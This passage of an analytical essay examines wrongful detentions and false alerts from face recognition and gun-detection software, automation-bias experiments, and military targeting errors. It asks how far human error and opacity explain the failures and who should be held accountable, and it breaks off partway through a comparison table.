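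The sources link the software to his detention, but they do not necessarily show a false match. Israeli intelligence officials told The New York Times that after the scan had established who he was, a program found his name on a list of wanted people. If so, the software recognised the right man and the list was wrong, and a more accurate face model would also have identified him. The army said at the time that it had questioned him because of intelligence about contacts between civilians and armed groups. It has not published how his name came to be on a list, or who checked the entry.

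The same doubt applies to the other wrongful detentions. A civilian whom the software "wrongly flagged" may have resembled a wanted man, or may have been correctly matched to their own file, which listed them in error, perhaps because of a score from software like Lavender. To tell which happened, investigators would need the checkpoint image, the photograph it matched, the score and the intelligence behind the listing.

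### Robert Williams and the ninth candidate

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's security video through a database that included driving licence photographs. The ninth candidate on the list was an expired licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man. In their report to Detroit police, the state police warned that the result was an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest.

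A detective then placed Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. The contractor, who had seen only the video of the theft, picked Williams. Police used this identification to obtain a warrant, and in January 2020 they arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his own face to show them the difference. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

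The false match and the false arrest have different explanations. The still was dim and grainy, and the software ranked eight other people above Williams, so the search gave little reason to suspect him in particular. Police arrested him because they treated the line-up as confirmation of the match. The line-up could not confirm it, because the contractor had no memory of the thief and was comparing Williams with the same video the software had used.

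An eyewitness may not correct a mistaken face search. Police investigating a carjacking in January 2023 used a face search to identify Porcha Woodruff, who was pregnant, as a suspect. They put her picture in a line-up, and the carjacking victim picked it out, Fortune (2023) reports. Face searches are good at finding lookalikes, and a close lookalike easily misleads someone trying to remember a stranger's face. Woodruff's was the third known allegation of wrongful arrest by Detroit police after a face search.

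Williams sued in 2021 with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The city settled in June 2024, paying him $300,000 and agreeing to rules that a court can enforce for four years. Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face search or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. They must also train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and audit every case since 2017 in which they used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant.

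The rule about line-ups addresses the root cause by requiring evidence from outside the search, which would have protected Williams, Woodruff and anyone wrongly matched after them. Better software might have kept Williams off the list, but another stranger would probably have been on it, and the police would have had no more evidence against that person.

### Angela Lipps and the Fargo police

The settlement did not bind other police forces. The ACLU of Georgia has listed more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States, the most recent in August 2025. Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, had one of the longest detentions. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after four children, according to WITN's *Grandmother says she was wrongfully put in jail for a crime* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for a series of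 bank frauds committed by a woman using a fake US Army identity card.

The lead came from police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had searched with Clearview AI, software that compares faces with billions of pictures collected from the internet. According to PPC Land, a Fargo detective then wrote that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. The Fargo police did not contact her before the arrest. The detective's comparison of faces mostly repeated the software's, and body type and hairstyle add little evidence because so many women share them.

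Lipps spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail as a fugitive from justice, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed on Bogus AI Evidence* (2026). She had been in custody for more than five months when prosecutors dropped the charges in December. A&E reports that a fundraising page in her name describes bank transactions that put her in Tennessee throughout, and that she says a detective learned this in a five-minute conversation. The records existed before the arrest, so the same conversation in July would probably have cleared her.

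Fargo police changed their explanation within a week. On 18 March 2026 the department said the arrest was based on more than the software, according to MPR News' *Fargo crime suspect says AI face recognition software failed* (2026). Six days later the police chief, Dave Zibolski, apologised for mistakes and announced new rules for face searches. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that he had only just learned that the match came from West Fargo's software and not from a state database. The department had therefore defended its safeguards without knowing which system had produced the lead. According to Reason's headline, the police still refused to apologise to Lipps herself.

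After an internal review, Zibolski's interim successor, Travis Stefonowicz, conceded that the first investigation "could have been more complete". One of Lipps's lawyers, Dane DeKrey, told Biometric Update that he believed hers was the country's longest wrongful detention involving AI, and that he was considering state and federal claims.

### Mobile Fortify

Immigration officers in the United States now run face searches in the street. Mobile Fortify, an app used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), identifies people from their fingerprints or a phone camera pointed at their face. Leaked emails revealed the app's existence in June 2025. 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* reports that the app relies on a system that Customs and Border Protection ordinarily uses to photograph people entering and leaving the country.

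Moving the software from airports to the street changed its task. A traveller at an airport stands still in front of a fixed camera, and the airline's passenger list can narrow the possible matches. An officer in the street may have to photograph a moving face in bad light, without such a list. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, officers were told in a leaked email to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", which calls for a one-to-many search.

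404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that officers scanned a detained woman during an immigration raid and the app returned two different names, both wrong. The account comes from a border official's later testimony, which 404 Media obtained. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status, but here the results contradicted each other, which alerted the officers. If the app had returned the same wrong name twice, which is quite possible when a database contains one good lookalike, the second scan would have seemed to confirm the first.

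The cause of the two errors is not public. The woman's photograph may have been missing from the database, the threshold may have been too low, or the pictures may have been poor. The app has no published error rate for use in the field, and one documented failure does not show how common such failures are.

Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrants' rights organisation, says that a person has no right to refuse a scan. It also describes a version of the app made for local police who cooperate with ICE. That version reportedly shows the officer only an instruction to release the person or contact ICE, with no detailed information about them. The officer therefore has no name, age or photograph that could show the app has identified the wrong person. It is unclear whether any police department uses this version. In November 2025, EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, and others wrote to the chief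 privacy officer of the Department of Homeland Security about ICE's use of the app.

### Test scores and errors in the field

Facial recognition software performs very well in good conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial programs on millions of official photographs. In its 2018 tests, about 0.2% of searches in a database of 26.6 million pictures failed to find the right person, compared with 4% in 2014, and the leading programs have improved since. That figure covers only searches for people who were in the database, so it does not measure how often a search for an absent person returns a stranger.

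A 2019 NIST study by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 facial recognition programs for false matches, using more than 18 million photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, many programs falsely matched people from some groups 10 to 100 times as often as people from others. False match rates were generally highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. The gap varied a great deal between programs, and some of the most accurate had no measurable gap in one-to-many searches, so it matters which program a police force buys.

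The UK's National Physical Laboratory measured the face search that British police ran on their national database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. At a lower threshold setting, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false candidate at these rates:

| Person in the search image | Searches returning a false candidate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
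| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

In 10,000 such searches for each group, the system would return the wrong person for about four pictures of white people and 990 pictures of Black women, a difference that a single average would not have shown.

Raising the threshold greatly reduced the differences, and police leaders ordered the change in 2024 after learning of the problem. They reversed the order the following month because forces complained of losing leads. According to police documents reported by The Guardian, the stricter setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost leads would have been correct, but the reversal also restored a known risk that fell mainly on Black and Asian people. The Home Office has since bought a different program, in which testers found no statistically significant bias.

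These figures don't measure a police force's error rate, because laboratories know who is in every picture, while detectives must search with whatever still the camera recorded. The share of leads that are right also depends on how often the culprit is in the database, just as gun alerts are less reliable where guns are rare. In June 2020 James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated that his department's software, used alone, would misidentify people about 96% of the time. His estimate was an impression rather than a measurement, but the software was a commercial product of the kind that does well in tests.

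Laboratory tests also don't measure what people do with the result. Fargo's software could have had a very low error rate and Lipps would still have gone to jail, because nobody checked where she had been. Most errors in the field go unrecorded. If a detective dismisses a candidate, nobody records a false match, and a person who pleads guilty to avoid a trial may never learn that a face search was involved.

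### The Kenwood alert

Kenwood High School used gun-detection software. It flagged an object in Taki Allen's hand while he and three other teenagers were waiting outside for a lift home after football practice. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image and forwarded it. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools, and the number of recipients from a report by Maryland's inspector general for education.

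| Time, 20 October 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The alert went to 15 people, ten of them in the county police department |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison reviewed the image and cancelled the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

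A police liaison had helped to cancel the alert 17 minutes before armed police arrived. Under the district's procedure, nobody takes further action after a cancellation, and principals receive alerts only for their awareness. But the principal received the alert when the reviewers did, before it was cancelled, and then missed the cancellation. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal told investigators about trying to reach safety staff, and learned of the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds.

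If the system had alerted the principal only after the reviewers confirmed the threat, the principal would have had no false alarm to pass on. But in a real attack, waiting for confirmation would delay the alert by a minute or two, when a principal might want to lock the doors. A safeguard with a smaller drawback would stop the error later in the process. *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's page about its lawsuit on behalf of the four students, recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. This would have worked at Kenwood whatever the principal had seen on the phone, and it would also work for future false alerts.

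The inspector general found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that extended slightly beyond the fingers. According to Matthews, the report also mentions the object's reflective surface. A company spokesperson attributed the false alarm to the lighting on the crisp packet and other problems with the image. These explanations are consistent, but they describe the image without establishing why the model scored it as a gun. Investigators would have to test altered images on the same version of the model to establish that.

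The students' complaint alleges that the software gave a 90% probability of a firearm. The district's record suggests that this figure should not have persuaded a reviewer, although it easily could have. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged, and under 1% of those it forwarded required a call to the police, so fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags ended in a justified call. The complaint goes too far in treating the rest as false positives, because some alerts, as Matthews points out, concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

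Government Technology reports that Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said that the system had responded as designed. In a statement to CNN, carried by ABC 17 News, the company said that "the process functioned as intended" by bringing about rapid human verification. The district superintendent said that the program "did what it was supposed to do". These statements fairly describe the first two minutes, when the software raised a possible threat and people rejected it, but they describe the next 17 poorly, because the system was also supposed to make sure that people noticed the cancellation.

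The inspector general also investigated complaints that the software targeted students of colour, and found no bias because it detects objects and does not use race or gender. This reasoning is weak, since a model can make more errors for one group without receiving any information about race, as happened in the British face searches. A better test would compare false alerts by skin colour across the thousands that the district has received. Allen's grandfather did not accept the finding. He also suggested that the principal might not have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could settle.

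### What courts and inspectors made public

Maryland's inspector general released the Kenwood findings within six weeks. The office has 16 posts and a yearly budget of $2.67 million. It can compel witnesses to testify and organisations to hand over records, and its reports are generally public unless they contain sensitive information, according to the Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The Navy took about a year to release its report on Gettysburg, with many conclusions blacked out, and the Pentagon has published nothing on Minab after nine months. Those events were far more complicated than a false alarm outside a school, and some of the evidence could help an enemy. But the main difference is that the Maryland office needs a reason to withhold a report, whereas a military command usually decides whether to release one.

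An inspector's powers are also limited. The office could not verify the district's claim that administrators had received training before the system went live, because nobody produced attendance logs. In an unrelated inquiry in 2025, the office reported that a county school board's refusal to cooperate had hindered its work.

Lawsuits have brought out different information. Williams's case revealed his place on the candidate list and the contractor's role in the line-up, and the settlement required Detroit to look for similar cases in its own files. Internal military reviews seldom look for similar cases publicly. NPR sued for and obtained the Pentagon's file on the van at Barisha, which suggests that courts can also force the release of military records, but the file came out years later and redacted. The men in the van had no settlement that could change American procedures, and no file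 on Abu Toha has been published.

Disclosures in civilian cases have mostly explained what people did and revealed much less about the software. The Kenwood model's training data, version and threshold are still not public, and a company can resist releasing them by claiming that they are trade secrets. Nothing released about these cases resembles the log from the Uber crash in Tempe, which recorded how the software's labels changed.

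That may change with the students' lawsuit, filed on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. The students seek damages and an order barring the district and police from using the software until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, describes the suit as a challenge to what such companies promise schools about accuracy. If the case reaches the point where the parties must exchange evidence, the students' lawyers can ask for the score, the threshold and the company's own tests.

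Omnilert faces another lawsuit, filed in May 2026 by a student wounded in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. The student alleges that the software failed to detect the gunman's pistol and that the company had not adequately disclosed how camera position, distance and lighting limit it. Neither court has ruled on the allegations. A lower detection threshold might have helped in Nashville if a camera had a usable view of the pistol, but schools would also have received more alerts like the one at Kenwood.

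## Whether "human error" is a root cause

For almost every error described so far, one can name a person who might have stopped it. The principal at Kenwood could have looked for a cancellation, and the Fargo detective could have telephoned Angela Lipps. The argument that such people caused the errors runs as follows:

1. The person had the authority to stop the action.
2. The person had information that contradicted the false label, or could have obtained it.
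3. So the person's failure to stop the action caused the error.

Human error is often a cause in the sense that the harm would not have happened without it. But correcting a root cause should also prevent similar errors, and replacing one officer with another who has the same training, screen and deadline may not do that.

### The case for blaming the person who decided

Legal duties stay with people, however much of the work a machine does. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating an aircraft. Elish (2019) notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that courts have consistently upheld this, although autopilots now control most of a typical flight. Commanders have good reason to defend the same principle for weapons, because nobody can discipline a program, and an officer who could blame one would have less reason to check its output.

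Vendors can add that they do not choose the targets or set the deadlines. Former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the Iran war had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) make the argument more carefully in *What is Human in Judgment*. They regard overreliance on targeting software as human error, not a fault of the software, unless an organisation's procedures tell people to follow the software's recommendations uncritically. In that case, they attribute the error to senior decisions. This exception may cover more cases than it seems, because an organisation can teach uncritical trust through drills, default settings and deadlines without putting this in written procedures.

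A user's error can be hard to separate from a vendor's. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes an American regulator's investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software. The regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a part. It also found that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Both findings can be true of the same crash, and a company can often design against misuse that it can foresee.

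### Time and visible evidence

People with the authority to stop an action also need time to use it, and the Patriot crew in Kuwait had very little. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that people reviewing AI-assisted targets have an "exceedingly small" window to do so. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

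Commanders sometimes create the shortage of time themselves. If ten officers have one eight-hour shift to review 1,000 proposed targets, each target gets an average of 4.8 minutes of one officer's time. An officer who misses something in that time has made an error, but whoever set the number of targets made that error likely.

The premise about contrary information also fails in some accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. Elish explains that the control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had a stall warning, but it stopped when the nose rose so high that the computer rejected its own readings. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right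 response, the warning started again.

Sometimes a system's operators don't know about a fault that others have already found. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. The crew had no means of seeing this error, so they could not have corrected it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

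USS Vincennes is a much better case for the second premise, because the sailor who reported that the aircraft was descending had a console that showed it climbing. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), ARI's policy paper on military AI, therefore goes too far in calling brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems". The paper is right that many conditions for oversight are fixed by the time a system reaches its users, but training and accurate fault reports can still improve how people use it.

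### How the Army and Navy taught crews to use automation

The CSET study compares Patriot with Aegis to find out how much an organisation influences its operators. The two systems have similar modes, ranging from manual identification to automatic firing.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, whereas the Navy preferred human decisions. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify an aircraft, and they could do so even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army biased its crews towards the machine and the Navy towards people.

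This agrees with what the RAF board and Hawley found about the training of Patriot crews. But the comparison covers two organisations and a few accidents, includes no error rates, and involves systems with different missions.

The Navy manual also complicates the contrast. It told sailors that if time was short and no correct IFF reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who followed this instruction could misidentify a friendly aircraft without trusting a computer. The CSET study says that Aegis identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the operators had to infer this from a civilian code and a rising altitude, so the crew misread evidence rather than simply overruling the system.

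### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can measure how readily people follow bad advice when no lives are at stake. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with either 7 or 10 seconds for each.

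In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly chose whether its recommendation would be right or wrong.

After adjustment for other differences, people with the least AI knowledge and experience changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, then learn its limits as they learn more.

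The result is stronger evidence of influence than of error, because it includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own judgement to a machine's.

The 2026 study by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin is more useful because it analyses right and wrong advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison of right and wrong advice uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it.

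| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of those trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of those trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The fourth row is the most relevant to a false label. It covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for factors such as practice scores and AI background. By this estimate, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the machine's wrong advice.

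The last row is harder to interpret. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it. The reported number, 516, is so close to this that it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer may therefore count as having "rejected" correct advice. If so, the figure greatly overstates distrust of the AI.

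The study does not prove that military training reduced automation bias. The public took the survey in 2022, and AI tools had become much more common by the time the cadets took it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it, and none of them had to decide whether to kill anyone. Still, the gap between the cadets and the public is a reason to doubt that overreliance is a fixed human weakness.

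Cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from an adviser described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6% for one described as still in testing. Both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often in the experiment, so the difference was not well-calibrated trust, although Kahn and colleagues interpret it that way. The official assurance made cadets more willing to change their minds, and a mistaken assurance from an army could have the same effect on its officers, which matters when assigning blame for their errors.

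The cadet study measured only the errors people make by following wrong advice, not those they make by failing to act when a machine gives no warning. Some Central Command staff reportedly made the second kind of error by relying on Maven to flag stale data. Ten short trials also cannot reproduce months of work with a system that is nearly always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which the cadet study cites, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. More reliable software could therefore make the remaining errors harder for people to catch.

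### Human error as the start of an inquiry

Safety researchers have long objected to inquiries that stop at "human error". Jerome Lederer, a leading aviation accident investigator, argued in 1974 that calling an accident "pilot error" does not explain why it happened. He wanted more specific categories, which Elish quotes, including errors caused by an aircraft's design, by ignorance, by the environment and by deliberate bad practice. These causes call for different corrections. For example, a better display may prevent an error caused by design but will do little about a pilot who knowingly breaks the rules.

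Elish argues that when people stop looking for causes too early, the nearest operator takes the blame for an accident, even if the operator had little control over it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Newspapers blamed human error for the Three Mile Island accident within two weeks. It later emerged that managers had ignored persistent trouble with a filter and told workers to save time and money on valve tests. After the Uber crash in Tempe, the police chief said the company was probably not at fault and the operator might face charges. Federal investigators published their preliminary report on the software failures two months later.

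Elish does not claim that operators are always innocent, or that every automated system shifts blame onto them. She gives the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, as a counterexample. The press blamed the computer, partly because inquiries had assigned fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. She expects misplaced blame mainly right after a highly publicised accident. Her argument is about public perception and does not settle who is legally liable.

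### A mistaken strike without target-recognition software

On 29 August 2021, an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. People chose the target by watching video and interpreting intelligence reports, and no published finding attributes the mistake to target-recognition software.

Three days earlier, a suicide bombing at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. Intelligence reports warned of another attack, this one involving a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts followed such a car for eight hours, unaware that its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. When men unloaded jugs at a compound, commanders had reports that an Islamic State cell leader was delivering supplies. According to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald, the compound was the aid organisation's headquarters, and the supposed explosives men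 later loaded were probably water canisters. Analysts had judged one package to be explosive partly because of its "careful handling", according to military documents described in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 directly involved in the strike. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises his classified report. He found no violation of law and attributed the deaths to execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for an existing belief.

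Said also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before launch. He told reporters that the child was not "100 percent obvious" even afterwards, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). The team had little time to notice the child, but it had spent most of a day building its case that the car was a threat. The more important missed chance was probably to find out who occupied the compound.

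Confirmation bias is itself a human error, so naming it is only the start of an explanation. Said's most practical recommendation, reported in Dawn's *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10*, was to assign someone on the strike team to question its conclusions. The New York Times found that Pentagon records of earlier air strikes had repeatedly pointed to the same bias. In one example, rescuers hurrying to a bombed site were mistaken for fighters. Because different teams had made this kind of error, replacing the Kabul team probably would not have ended it.

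If software had labelled the Corolla a threat, many people would probably have called the strike an AI error, even though the analysts reached the same conclusion without it. So the use of software in other cases doesn't prove that it misled anyone. Investigators could test this by giving the recorded video and reports to 40 trained teams and showing the software's label to only half of them. If 13 of the 20 teams with the label approved the strike and 12 of the 20 without it did too, the label probably made little difference. If only four of the teams without the label approved it, that would be strong evidence that the label influenced the decision.

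Software can still make a familiar human error more damaging. The mistaken assumption in Kabul led to an attack on one car, but a wrong rule or an outdated database can produce many false targets before anyone notices.

### When a systemic finding becomes an excuse

The Kabul case also supports the main reply to safety researchers, that an inquiry can spread responsibility so widely that nobody is held accountable. Said called the errors an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people and left discipline to the chain of command, but the commanders who reviewed his report recommended none. SBS's *No US troops to be punished over Kabul drone strike* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, blamed a breakdown in process and execution and ruled out negligence, misconduct and poor leadership.

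A critic quoted by Common Dreams (2021) asked how there could have been a mistake if "no one acted wrongly". Careful people can make mistakes because misleading evidence sometimes leads them to false conclusions. But Kirby's answer is unsatisfying because leaders are responsible for the process. If poor communication contributed to ten deaths, someone should explain who was supposed to share the information and who approved a procedure with no independent challenge. A systemic finding should identify more people who need to answer questions, including those far from the strike.

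Elish's theory fits this outcome poorly, because no operator in Kabul took the blame on behalf of the institution. Military inquiries can err by disciplining the nearest operator for a fault in the system, or by blaming the system and excusing everyone who ran it.

### Who should answer, and what must change

Investigators can avoid both mistakes by asking separately who should answer for the act and what must change to prevent another. To judge a person's conduct, they need to know what the person knew, how much time was available, and which duties the person could reasonably have carried out. To decide what must change, they should ask what other competent people would do in the same position.

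Testing comparable crews in a simulator can help with the second task. If nine out of ten repeat the error, replacing the original crew will achieve little. If only one does, the original crew's conduct needs a closer look. But a high repetition rate does not excuse everyone. If all ten skip a required check, investigators should ask which commanders allowed that to become normal.

| Case | Who should answer, and for what | What must change |
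|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The operator, for not watching the road; Uber's managers, for weak supervision | The software's handling of relabelled objects, and the monitoring of operators |
| Tornado | Those who set the classification criteria and firing doctrine, more than the crew who followed them | The criteria, the doctrine and the training |
| Kabul | The strike team, for its unverified assumptions; commanders, for the procedures | Information sharing, and an independent challenge before a strike |

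The two answers need not identify the same person or be equally important. The Navy held Gettysburg's captain responsible, but a new captain would have had the same faulty IFF.

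## Whether opacity blocked accountability

Deciding who should be held accountable for an error takes evidence, and in most of the recent cases the organisations that hold the evidence have not released it. Many critics of military AI have a deeper worry, which calls for a different remedy. They fear that even with all the evidence, nobody could explain a learned model's mistake, so nobody could fairly be held accountable for it.

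### Four kinds of opacity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three reasons why people cannot find out how an algorithm reached a result. The organisation that runs the algorithm may keep its workings secret. The people trying to understand it may lack technical training. Or the model may be so complex that even an expert with full access cannot follow it, because it combines a huge number of learned values in ways that do not resemble human reasoning.

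Missing expertise may explain the weak reasoning by which Maryland's inspector general cleared the Kenwood gun-detection software of racial bias.

Missing records are a fourth, more practical kind of opacity. If nobody saved the image, the score or the software version, neither a court order nor an expert can recover them. In one New Jersey drink-driving case, the data from a breath-testing device no longer existed because each recalibration erased them. US Central Command likewise could not say whether AI had helped to select the target of the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

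A court can order an organisation to disclose what it keeps secret, and a victim's lawyers can hire an expert to explain what they don't understand. To prevent missing records, somebody has to decide before the accident to keep them. Complexity is the most troubling source of opacity because it may have no remedy.

### The responsibility gap

In its simplest form, the argument that opacity prevents accountability runs as follows:

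1. Holding someone accountable for a system's error requires knowing why the system made it.
2. Learned models do not reveal why they give a particular output.
3. So nobody is accountable for the errors of learned models.

The philosophers who developed the idea relied more on control than on explanation. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the usual division of responsibility, in which the operator answers for a machine that works as its manual describes and the manufacturer answers for one that does not. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this division, because neither can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, at great cost to the company. He calls neural networks "black boxes" because people can only feed them test patterns and observe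 the results, whereas they can inspect and correct the written rules of older programs.

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong people, and they could not predict what it would learn. The commander did not control its choice. Punishing the machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but cannot bear full responsibility for them. He concludes that using them would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

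Sparrow's example excludes misclassification, because he specifies that the aircraft made no targeting error. He accepts that having a human approve each attack avoids the problem for the time being, but adds that a version of it returns when a pilot relies on an AI system's friend-or-foe labels. The position of an officer using Maven is much closer to that pilot's.

Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that change themselves while in use. Maven's models changed during the war in Ukraine because people decided to retrain them. Those people could test the results, so they had more control than the owner of the lift in Matthias's example.

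### Command, deployment and the state

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty if subordinates commit war crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The doctrine fits software badly, since a program cannot commit a crime, but the broader idea that commanders can answer for acts they did not commit is more useful. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the problem of assigning responsibility looks insoluble only when one searches for a single culprit, and that the chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility among many people.

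Another reply is that the officer who decides to use the weapon is responsible for its errors. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will miss, and Sparrow concedes that existing autonomous weapons are similar. He thinks holding the officer responsible becomes unfair once machines really choose their own targets. For today's classifiers, though, it is usually reasonable to ask what the officer knew about the error rate and what checks the officer ordered. Answering those questions requires test reports and records of decisions, but seldom an account of how the model works internally.

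Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a senior enough person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would give victims someone to address, but agreeing to take the blame does not make a person guilty. No commander in the cases described so far is known to have made such a promise.

Governments can also be responsible. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, explains that a state is responsible in international law if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations, whether or not anyone proves that an individual was culpable. A commander is an organ of the state, so the commander's unlawful decision to use a weapon is enough to make the state responsible, however opaque the weapon's software is. According to the Asser Institute,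 a research centre for international law in The Hague, *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (Boutin, 2022) extends this responsibility to states that develop or buy a system without ensuring that it complies with the law.

Pacholska finds a responsibility gap in the law of war. In her example, an automated system guarding a base flags a group approaching at night with machetes. They are villagers fleeing an attack, but they ignore the warnings, human sentries judge them hostile, and the commander orders fire. If the commander took every feasible precaution, Pacholska considers it defensible to say that the attack broke no law, because the mistake was honest and reasonable. The state would then bear no legal responsibility for the deaths. AI does not cause this gap, since the result would be the same if the sentries had made the mistake without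 software.

Judging whether a mistake was reasonable still requires evidence about how the target was checked. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She adds that if planners fed old data into a targeting system, that would itself be a failure to take precautions. Both arguments can be made without explaining a model's output.

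These replies address different complaints. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is people's awareness of their duty to prevent harm. A payment by the state may help a bereaved family, but they can receive it without learning why their relative died and without anyone having to correct the software.

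### What the main cases show

The table compares nine cases. "None known" means that no discipline, lawsuit or compensation has become public.

| Case | What is known of the system's output | What is not public, and who holds it | Consequences | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Each label and predicted path | Training data (Uber) | Operator pleaded guilty to endangerment; Uber settled with relatives | Gap in the evidence about training |
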